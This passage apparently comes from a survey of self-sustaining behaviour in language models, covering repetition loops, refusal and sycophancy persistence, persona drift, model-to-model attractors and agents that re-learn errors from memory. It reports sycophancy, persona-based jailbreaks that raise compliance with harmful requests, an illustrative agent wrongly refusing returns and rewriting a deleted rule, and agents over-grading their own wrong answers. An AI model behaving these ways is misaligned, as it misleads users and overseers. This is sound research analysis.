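As training data improved and models grew, loops became less of a problem. They returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training data, looped in 4%.

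In one case, researchers had the large model continue from everything the small model had written before its final loop. The large model made progress and did not loop. The same text can therefore lead to a loop with one set of weights but not with another.

Pipis and colleagues also built a toy task in which a loop forms without reinforcement. A path leads from a start to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The walks in the training data step forward 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. The model could not learn which branch was right, so it split the 70% among all five, giving each a probability of about 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, was therefore the most likely single move. Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction, often without reaching the goal.

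In this loop, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant from one visit to the next. The model's own move kept returning it to the junction, but the record of earlier visits did not affect what it did there. When the researchers made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. They call this growing confidence a catalyst rather than the root cause. A long loop alone therefore doesn't show that its older copies have any influence, so one has to look at how the probability changes.

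Loops are much rarer in the leading closed models that researchers have tested. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems of the kinds that provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. One open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62% of them. Among closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% when they reasoned before answering, and neither looped on two ordinary benchmarks. Nearly all their loops were runs of digits. The figures may be slightly too high because some calculations correctly produce repeating digits, although a limit of 500 digits per problem was meant to prevent that.

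Reasoning models also repeat whole statements. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal state as it wrote them, and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording. A detector based on these states caught 64% to 76% of such loops, typically well over a thousand tokens in advance, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of runs without a loop.

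Open models from 2026 still loop on some simple requests. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest Gemma 4 model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". On six other prompts, most of them reworded from ones known to cause trouble, the four Gemma 4 models looped in 46 of 384 attempts. Small edits to the weights, such as reversing the sign of one neuron's output, reduced this to 12.

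### How long a loop lasts

A loop ends when the model produces a token that departs from the repeated passage. Until then the context is completely determined, since it consists of the prompt and some number of copies. Chen and Wang use this to calculate how long a loop will last. Let Qₙ be the probability that the model completes another copy when the context already holds *n* copies. Starting from *k* copies, the probability of at least *m* more is

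Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

Suppose, as an invented example, that Qₙ is always 0.9. The probability of at least *m* more copies is then 0.9ᵐ, which is 35% for ten copies and 0.5% for fifty. This probability shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so the loop is certain to end, after an average of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 further copies. Repetition has no effect on later repetition here, as in the toy task with the junction.

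Now suppose that the loop strengthens itself, with Qₙ = 1 − 0.5/n². With one copy in the context the model has an even chance of writing another. With two copies the chance is 0.875, with three 0.944, and with ten 0.995. The running product is 0.5, then 0.44, 0.41 and 0.40, and it never falls below

sin(π√0.5) / (π√0.5) ≈ 0.36

So half of these loops end at once, but about 36% never end at all.

A loop can last for ever only if the chances of escape at each step, 1 − Qₙ, have a finite sum. If Qₙ = 1 − 0.5/n², the sum is about 0.82, so this is possible. If Qₙ = 1 − 0.5/n, the sum grows without limit, so every loop ends eventually, even though Qₙ approaches 1. About 6% of these loops still last for at least 100 further copies.

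Chen and Wang measured token probabilities in eleven open models over up to 200 copies of the repeated text. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop at any one token ranged from about 1 in 400 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 65 million for Gemma-2-9B. If that chance applied at every token, a 20-token sentence would repeat about 20 more times on average in the first model and about three million more times in the second. Because software cuts off a reply after a set number of tokens, a loop of three million copies is in practice no different from an endless one.

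### How sampling and penalties break loops

Xu and colleagues point out that random sampling helps in two ways. It produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and it lets the model leave a loop even when the repeated token is the most probable one.

Most software doesn't sample from the full list of tokens, however. Top-*p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. At a threshold of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages they tested, depending on the model, stayed locked at every token through the last ten copies measured, compared with none when sampling from the full list.

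Removing the threshold has limited benefit. At a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens, Qwen3-4B looped until the token limit in 53 of 360 replies without any threshold, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, the number of looping replies fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. But the share of replies in which the Llama model gave at least 90% of the requested items dropped from 53% to 23%.

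Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. A fixed penalty only raises the probability at which a position locks. Subtracting 1 from the token's score moves this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 moves it to 0.9945, which a strongly reinforced loop may still exceed. A penalty that grows with every repetition will eventually outweigh the reinforcement, provided the software counts repetitions far enough back.

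Repetition penalties can introduce errors, because useful text repeats itself too. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty on one Gemma 4 model, it produced a nonexistent programming command instead of repeating the correct one, and "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models on their own computers, grows with the length of the repeated passage. In Chen and Wang's tests, it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse the same expressions.

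DRY also misses some loops. It restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting, so its penalty stays small in lists and data files. Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of repetitions, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 structured replies from five models, the number of loops that ran to the token limit fell from 150 to zero.

### Removing the copies or blocking a cycle

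Circular dependence requires that the model's writing adds copies to the context and that those copies keep the writing going. The first condition holds automatically in a loop, because whatever the model writes joins its context. The self-reinforcement curve is evidence that the second holds too. With many copies of "Answer is A" in the context, the last token is almost certain, but its probability falls to 0.03 when all the copies are removed.

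A test on loops that models had fallen into themselves supports the same conclusion. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts designed to cause loops. When its software detected a loop, it removed the repeated passages from the key-value cache so that the model could no longer attend to them. The share of runs that looped fell by more than 90 percentage points. The software also thinned out the rest of the context and could step in again if the loop came back, so removing the copies may not account for the whole drop. But the loops would probably not have been so easy to end if the copies had not been sustaining them.

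The weights and the prompt are enough to start the loop, and the accumulated copies then make it harder to leave. If someone cut the crater text back to the original prompt and ran greedy decoding again, the model would repeat the same calculation and write the same loop.

Blocking a single cycle is a weaker intervention. If the software forces a different word into the middle of one copy, the earlier copies remain in the context, and Yan and colleagues' results with partly random copies suggest that they would still raise the probability of the old sentence. Mahaut and Franzon's sampling tests are the closest to such a block. When the prompt already held several copies, random choices seldom ended the repetition. The model often began repeating something else in the natural setting but usually kept repeating the same text in the pasted setting.

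A lasting block is more effective. With Chen and Wang's growing penalty, a few loops still appeared in structured replies, but they typically ended after five or six repetitions. The loops therefore meet the criterion of circular dependence where the probability of another repetition rises with the number of copies. Precariousness needs separate evidence that the copies would lose their influence if the model stopped repeating them.

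### The objection from inserted text

Most of the evidence for self-reinforcement comes from sentences that researchers pasted in, whose probability rose even though the model hadn't written them. One could object that this differs from a habit, because the loop depends on repeated text, whoever wrote it, while a person forms a habit such as nail-biting by repeating their own behaviour.

But Egbert and Barandiaran's trained robots also got their first patterns from outside. The case for calling the result a habit was that the robots' own later movements renewed the nodes. By the same standard, it doesn't matter who wrote the first few copies of a sentence, as long as the model writes the later ones and these keep the loop going.

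This answers the part of the objection about circular dependence, but experiments with pasted text are still not a good substitute for natural loops. Mahaut and Franzon found that the two differ in the model's confidence, the attention heads involved and the response to sampling. The differences were smaller in a model with 70 million parameters, and they seemed to shrink in later cycles as copies filled the context. Pasted text therefore probably gives a fair picture of a long-running loop, but a poor one of how a loop begins.

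## Persistence and drift of behaviour and personas in a conversation

A model can repeat a kind of behaviour without repeating its wording. It may refuse one request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and the next with a paragraph on why the topic is dangerous. The copying behind repetition loops would do little to produce the second refusal, because the two replies share almost no text. But the first refusal is still in the context window when the next request arrives, and it might make another refusal more likely.

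### Conversations as chains of states

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used six sets of questions. Two sets contain requests that a model may refuse. Two are trivia sets, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The last two test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In one of these, a user who claims expertise proposes a wrong answer and asks if the model agrees. In the other, a self-doubting user proposes the right answer, and a reply that fails to confirm it counts as sycophantic.

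For each model and question set, the researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns under greedy decoding. Software labelled the replies by searching for the correct answer or for set phrases such as "I cannot". When they checked 900 labels by hand, 6.5% were wrong.

Each conversation then becomes a string of states, such as refused, refused, answered, refused. Simhi and colleagues modelled these strings as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The probabilities come from counting. To find how often one refusal follows another, they divided the number of refusals that came right after a refusal by the number of all replies that did. On SORRY-Bench, one of the refusal sets, the averages over the three models were:

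| | Refuses next | Answers next |
|---|---|---|
| Refused just now | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Answered just now | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Their measure of persistence is the sum of the diagonal, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Mathematicians call this sum the trace of the matrix, but it has nothing to do with traces in the sense of lasting marks, so "diagonal sum" is the safer name here. If the last reply made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the diagonal sum would be exactly 1. The excess over 1 has a simple meaning:

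1.57 − 1 = 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57

A refusal is 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after an answer.

In a Markov chain, this gap shrinks by the same factor with every reply. Two replies later it is 0.57² = 0.32, and five replies later, 0.57⁵ = 0.06. Whatever the model did at the start, its probability of refusing approaches 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10) = 0.77. Refusals still come in longer runs, averaging 1/0.10 = 10 refusals, compared with about 4 for a model that refused at the same overall rate regardless of its last reply.

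In the matrix, the chance of leaving a run of refusals is 0.10 however long the run has been, whereas in the strongest repetition loops every further copy made the next one more likely. Simhi and colleagues also tested the effect of older replies and found that those two and three steps back had some effect, but much less than the latest.

Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, with diagonal sums of 1.57 and 1.59. The sums for sycophancy were 1.33 with the self-doubting user and 1.14 with the confident one, and those for wrong answers were 1.13 and 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested only on trivia and sycophancy, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40.

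### Similar questions in a row

These figures are weak evidence for an effect of history. Simhi and colleagues sorted the questions so that similar ones came one after another, which made the conversations coherent. But even a model with no access to its earlier replies tends to treat similar questions similarly.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about medicines, regardless of its earlier replies. Each conversation stays on one of these topics, and half of all replies are refusals. The share of refusals among replies that follow a refusal is then (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. By symmetry, the share of answers among replies that follow an answer is also 0.82. The diagonal sum is 1.64, higher than any of the averages over the three models, even though the conversation history has no effect on the replies.

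When the researchers shuffled the questions, the mean diagonal sum over the six sets fell from 1.31 to 1.06. Refusal fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that a change of topic weakens the influence of earlier replies. That may be true, but shuffling also breaks up the clusters of similar questions, which would lower the sum by itself.

A further test on the Llama model avoids much of this problem. Simhi and colleagues cut each question set to 200 so that questions recurred across conversations, then compared the model's replies to the same question after different preceding states. The diagonal sums were now between 1.03 and 1.20, so a behaviour was 3 to 20 percentage points more likely if the previous reply had also shown it. Depending on the set, the model gave both kinds of reply to 9% to 33% of the recurring questions. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so differing replies to the same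 question must come from the rest of the conversation.

However, the rest of the conversation includes the user's earlier questions. A model that has just refused has usually just received a dangerous request, and that request may make the next refusal more likely regardless of how the model responded to it. A test of the refusal's own effect would keep the earlier request, replace the refusal with an answer, and check what the model does next. Without that test, the evidence that a refusal promotes later refusals is only suggestive, and the effect looks much smaller than 57 points.

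### The angle between hidden states

*Old Habits Die Hard* also examines the models' internal vectors. The researchers took the vector for the first token of each reply, from a layer 85% of the way through the network. They averaged the vectors for replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that did not, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with larger diagonal sums (rank correlation 0.78).

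When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its vector rotated on average only about 77% of the full angle, as if it had kept part of its previous state. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap.

The shuffled conversations are evidence against taking the trap literally. Shuffling removed most of the persistence but barely changed the angles (for Llama on SORRY-Bench, 69 degrees instead of 67), so a wide angle can't be enough to hold a model in place. The angle more likely reflects how sharply the weights distinguish refusing from answering, which is a disposition. The vectors also aren't a separate store of the past, since the model computes them from the text, as it does the contents of the key-value cache. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish causation.

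### How an assigned persona fades

A persona is the character a model presents in a conversation, and it covers many kinds of behaviour. A developer can assign one in the system prompt, for example by telling a chatbot to be cheerful or to answer only in French. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long models keep following such instructions. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with a probe question and a short program to score the answer. For the French prompt, the program used language-detection software to estimate how likely the answer was to be in French.

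After each conversation, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with the probe question, and had the model reply from the history up to that point. In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other speaker's system prompt, which it could pick up only from that speaker's messages. The model drifted from its own prompt even when the other speaker had no system prompt.

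Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its prompt. They added up the attention shares that the newest token gave to the prompt:

π(t) = Σ αₜᵢ, taken over all tokens *i* in the system prompt

In the plotted attention head, from the smaller Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next turn, after the other speaker's message had entered the context. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen a little with every token. A 100-token prompt would have received 10% of the attention at the 1,000th token and 5% at the 2,000th.

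So the other speaker's words seem to have displaced the prompt, while the model's own words hardly did. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for a simplified model, in which the vectors for text that the model generates stay within a narrow cone of directions, while text from outside widens the cone. They claim only that drift and falling attention occur together, but they found that artificially raising attention to the system prompt made the models follow it better, with less loss of performance than two other methods. This is some evidence that attention plays a causal part.

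### Two forces on a persona

As a conversation gets longer, the model pays less attention to the prompt, which would make a persona fade. But each reply in character also joins the context, and a model trained to continue text tends to keep a speaker consistent. After ten replies in French, for example, the transcript itself is a good reason to expect an eleventh. This growing record would help the persona sustain itself, because earlier replies in character would make later ones more likely.

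An experiment with the French chatbot could separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the model's earlier replies. After eight rounds, one could delete the prompt but leave the French replies in place. If the model continues in French, those replies are enough to sustain the behaviour. One could also keep the prompt and replace the replies with English translations. If the model immediately returns to French, the prompt is enough on its own. The other speaker's messages would have to stay the same throughout. The experiments that replaced a model's earlier replies with filler or with "Acknowledged" used the same method, but they measured errors and task success rather than personas.

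*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a study of reminders, provides indirect evidence. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four models acting as judges rated the latest passage on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the software inserted one at fixed points or whenever the score had moved too far from its first value.

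| What the model received | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its persona | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| The whole persona description again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| An instruction written for the current lapse | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the reminders slowed the drift, and none stopped it. Timing them by the measured drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

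The software showed the model each reminder for a single reply and then removed it, but the reply written under its influence stayed in the transcript. If replies in character did much to sustain a persona, the benefit should have outlasted the reminder, but it mostly did not. With reminders on the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed across intervals that contained one (−0.55 points for the short reminder and +0.82 for the full description). Across intervals without one, it fell by 4.77 and 5.19 points, respectively.

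Leins and colleagues note that this comparison is only descriptive. The intervals without a reminder include the first one, before any reminder had arrived, so the two groups of intervals also differ in their position in the conversation. The score counts only symptoms that show in the latest passage, so a student who has already described the day's troubles may score lower just because there are fewer left to mention. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a persona that sustains itself, because the models' earlier in-character replies stayed in their context throughout and were not enough to keep the persona going.

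The persona remains in the context. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still answered in line with their persona when asked about it directly, but showed less and less of it in free conversation.

### Drift that levels off

Drift need not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation along with a statement of the original goal. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In one task, models had to keep to a format and a formal tone over eight turns while the user pushed for a chattier style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models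 and showed no sign of runaway growth.

To estimate this level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If *b* is negative, the expected change in divergence is zero at D* = −a/b. If a = 10 and b = −0.5, D* is 20. A divergence of 30 would then fall by 5 on average, and a divergence of 10 would rise by 5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated D* was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

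Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative *b* as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but *b* would also be negative if the turns had no influence on one another. Suppose the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around 20. A draw of 30 would usually be followed by a lower one and a draw of 10 by a higher one, and the fitted *b* would be about −1. A steady level of divergence therefore doesn't show that the model's earlier replies are keeping it steady. The conversations were also short, and distance from GPT-4.1's predictions is not the same as a change of persona.

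In the ADHD study, the score of the models without reminders was still falling at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that the other speaker may explain the difference. A shop assistant who asks what the customer wants to buy brings the customer's goal back into the conversation, whereas the student's friend never restated the persona.

### The default persona and the user's part in it

A chat model has a persona even if nobody assigns one, because training has taught it to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model keeps to this role. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's internal vectors for each role. They then subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the model's mean vector when answering as itself, which gave a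 direction *v* that they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis at any moment is the projection of its current vector *h* onto *v*, ⟨h, v⟩.

Pushing a model along the axis changes how it presents itself. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

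Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages associated with drift included disclosures of emotional distress and demands that the model say what its existence was like. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in role.

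A model away from the assistant end is more likely to do harm. When the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, its position after the first turn predicted how often it would comply (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). To prevent this, they put a floor τ under the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The formula leaves *h* unchanged if its projection is above τ and otherwise raises the projection to τ. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four capability tests.

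Circular dependence requires a model's position to depend on its own earlier positions. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before.

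This is evidence against a persona sustaining itself, but it isn't conclusive. Their analysis did not include the model's previous position as a predictor, so we can't tell how much that position would have added. As they also note, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A model that answers a distressed user with great intimacy may get a more intimate message back, which moves the model further in the same direction. The user's replies would then help sustain the drift, and a test that held the user's messages fixed would miss this effect.

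### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no human brings the conversation back to a task. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model and its testing, that such conversations tended to end in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words. One explanation the paper cites, from the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, so a small bias grows with every exchange.

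In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same spiritual bliss state in seven models from several developers. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages under a prompt that gave them "complete freedom to explore any topic". Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, sorted the dialogues into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed in them. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The state therefore also occurs in other developers' models, and not all of Anthropic's models reliably reach it.

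Ko and Geiping studied a less open situation, in which two models debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly differences in manner. When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates began in a region common to all the models and moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to argue, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds.

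Their numerical test for these regions is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final messages, and treat any result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes the spread within each group, so the result is above 1 even if both groups have the same centre. The repeated runs and the differences in what the models wrote are better evidence. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model.

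They also paired different models. In these debates, a model's final message usually fell between where it ended when debating a copy of itself and where its partner ended when debating its own copy. Ko and Geiping express the movement as a fraction, with 0 for none and 1 for movement all the way to the partner's usual end. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. These fractions are probably somewhat too high, because two debates between the same copies on the same topic would also end at different points, and the calculation counts part of that random difference as movement towards the partner. But models also took on recognisable traits from their partners. Those that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies.

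### What convergence from different openings would show

Spiritual bliss is an attractor only if conversations reach it from many different starting points. Lopez-Sola and colleagues write that conversations do, and conclude that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. Their evidence is thin. The main dialogues all had the same framing prompt and opened with "Hello!", so the starting points differed mainly in which model was talking. In three of the seven models, dialogues mostly did not reach the state.

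Suppose, however, that one model did reach the same state from a greeting, a recipe and a tax question. An invented example shows what this would mean. Let *x* be how spiritual a message is, and suppose that each message depends on the one before it:

xₜ₊₁ = 2 + 0.8xₜ

Starting from 0, the next values are 2, 3.6 and 4.9, and starting from 20, they are 18, 16.4 and 15.1. Both sequences approach the same limit, 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, which depends only on the numbers 2 and 0.8. These stand for the weights and the framing prompt. The context supplies only the current value of *x*.

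The weights would determine the value at which the messages settle, but the model would still need the conversation in its context to reach that value and stay there. If somebody deleted the conversation before every message, *x* would return to 0 each time and the model would always write a 2. If somebody deleted it once, after the messages had reached 10, the next message would be a 2 again.

The bliss dialogues fit this picture in one respect, which is that the models reached silence and symbols only after many messages. Since the weights and the framing prompt stayed the same, the change must have come from the accumulated text. But any long, friendly conversation with no task might have the same effect, even if it isn't spiritual. One could test this by replacing the ecstatic messages with neutral ones of the same length and checking whether the next message is still ecstatic. If it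 isn't, then ecstatic messages keep producing the context that leads to more of them, and the state meets the criterion of circular dependence.

Convergence would also mean that the opening had lost its influence. In the robot simulations, one robot could have several habits, and which one it followed depended on what it had been doing. A model that ends up in the same state from every opening has no such variety. Its recent messages may sustain that state, but the model's dispositions determine its content.

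The debates between different models complicate this division of labour, because changing a model's partner changed where the model ended up, even though its weights stayed the same. An end state that seems characteristic of one model may therefore depend on the pair. In a dialogue between copies, half of the text in each copy's context comes from the other speaker, so if spiritual bliss does sustain itself, it does so through what both copies write.

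## Agents that act on records of their own earlier actions

A note in the shop's memory store can lead the agent to repeat a behaviour from one complaint when it handles the next. If the agent also saves a record of the new case, that record can influence how it handles a third, and so on. Each cycle can take days, and the behaviour persists only if a person or a program records it and later retrieves the record.

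Software usually guarantees that actions produce records. Whether the records then change what the agent does is a matter for experiment.

### Experience following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. Each agent stores records of tasks and what it did for each one. For a new task, the software retrieves the records with the most similar tasks (four for EHRAgent, one for AgentDriver, three for the CIC-IoT Agent) and shows them to the model as examples.

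For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved one and how similar the two outputs were. With EHRAgent, they compared the questions by the cosine similarity of their vectors and the outputs with software that detects plagiarised code. As the store filled up, the new tasks and their outputs both became more similar to the retrieved ones. They call this tendency *experience following*, and also found it when AgentDriver ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

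This correlation is weak evidence that the agents copied their records. Two nearly identical questions about patient records require nearly identical code, so a competent agent with an empty store would also give them similar answers. The plots show running averages over the whole series of tasks, which makes any two quantities that grow with the store look related. For AgentDriver, the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison of the predicted path with the correct path, not the retrieved one. That comparison would measure accuracy, though this may only be an error in the description.

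### Wrong records and later actions

A better test is to change what the records contain. For AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same record for each task but replaced the agent's recorded path with the correct one. The agent did better immediately with the corrected records, and when it stored everything it did, the gap between the two versions grew during the run. Both versions used the same tasks and the same choice of records, so the recorded actions must have made the difference. Part of the gap may still come from the help of good examples rather than the harm of bad ones, since a correct path also gives the agent information it lacked.

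The researchers also varied what the agents could store. All runs of an agent began with the same 100 or 180 records. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded.

| What the agent added to its store | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
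| What passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

If an agent adds no records of its actions to memory, those records can't influence what it does later. Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored every action than when they added none, but all three did better when they stored only actions that passed the strict check. Records of past actions can therefore sustain good behaviour as well as bad.

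Xiong and colleagues then tried deleting any record that the software had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. When they judged results against the correct answers, this raised EHRAgent's score to 42.7%, the CIC-IoT Agent's to 67.7%, and AgentDriver's by less than a point. Deleting rarely retrieved records as well cut EHRAgent's store from 784 records to 248 without reducing accuracy. But when a language model judged the results, deleting records with poor results lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%.

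Deletion tended to remove records whose tasks resembled the new task but whose outputs the agent had not followed. Xiong and colleagues think that such records gave the agent little guidance and left it to rely on its own reasoning. The gains from deletion are therefore not evidence that it broke a chain of copied errors.

### Do errors compound?

A growing disadvantage suggests that errors lead to further errors, but a store could also simply fill up with mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an agent errs on 20% of tasks when the retrieved record is correct and on 70% when it is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong records, the next generation of records is wrong with probability

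0.2 + 0.5w

If the store starts without errors, successive generations are wrong 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5% of the time, and the rate levels off at 40%. If wrong records had no influence, it would stay at 20%. So in the long run, half of the errors come from the agent's dispositions and half from its records. Dividing a real agent's errors this way would require its error rates after correct and after wrong records, but Xiong and colleagues compare overall success under different policies.

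Much research on faulty memory concerns attackers who plant false records, but an agent can also write false records itself. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no known correct answer to check its work against, so the agent or a similar model has to grade it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that agents grade their own wrong answers too highly, and that the wrong answers with the most inflated grades then have the most influence. They call this the Echo Gap.

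Inflated grades can give wrong records more influence even if the software ignores grades when it selects records, because an agent that sees a high grade next to a wrong answer may trust that answer more. The paper proves this effect by assuming that trust rises with the grade, which an experiment would have to establish.

In a test on database queries, an agent without memory answered 52.4% of questions correctly. An agent that graded its own stored answers got 54.0% right, and 56.9% when the researchers' method corrected its inflated grades. Self-graded memory helped slightly overall, even though it led the agent to keep reusing some wrong answers.

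### One error through four cycles

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery.

1. A customer ordered a kettle 33 days ago and received it 26 days ago. The agent mistakenly counts from the order date, refuses the return and saves a record of the case. The customer doesn't reply, so the agent marks the case as resolved.
2. A request to return a toaster brings up the kettle record. The agent counts from the order date again, refuses and saves a second record. It then looks through its records for lessons and writes a rule to count the 30 days from the order date.
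3. A customer wants to return a radio. The agent follows the rule, refuses and saves a third record. The owner notices the rule and deletes it, but leaves the three records.
4. A customer wants to return a fan. The agent reads the records of the kettle, the toaster and the radio, counts as it did then and refuses. When it next looks for lessons, all four records show the same method, and it writes the rule again.

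Deleting the rule had no lasting effect, because the records still contained the refusals. If the owner had deleted those too, the customer with the fan would have had the same chance of a correct answer as the customer with the kettle. But nothing in the stored memory caused the first miscount, so the agent might make the same mistake again even with no record of the first one.

### When a deleted rule comes back

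Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the return of a faulty rule *error reproduction*. The rule shapes what the agent does, the full record of its actions (the trajectory) goes into the memory store, and the agent derives a new faulty rule from that trajectory. This can happen even if the old rule is no longer in the store. It differs from error propagation, in which an agent reuses a faulty record or rule.

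They split the process into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the trajectories the agent draws on include one made under a faulty rule, *α* the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and *η* the chance that the store accepts that rule. The chance that all three happen is *qαη*. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, it is 0.1. The formula shows where someone could intervene, but it doesn't show that errors reproduce, because the agent might write faulty rules just as often from trajectories made without one.

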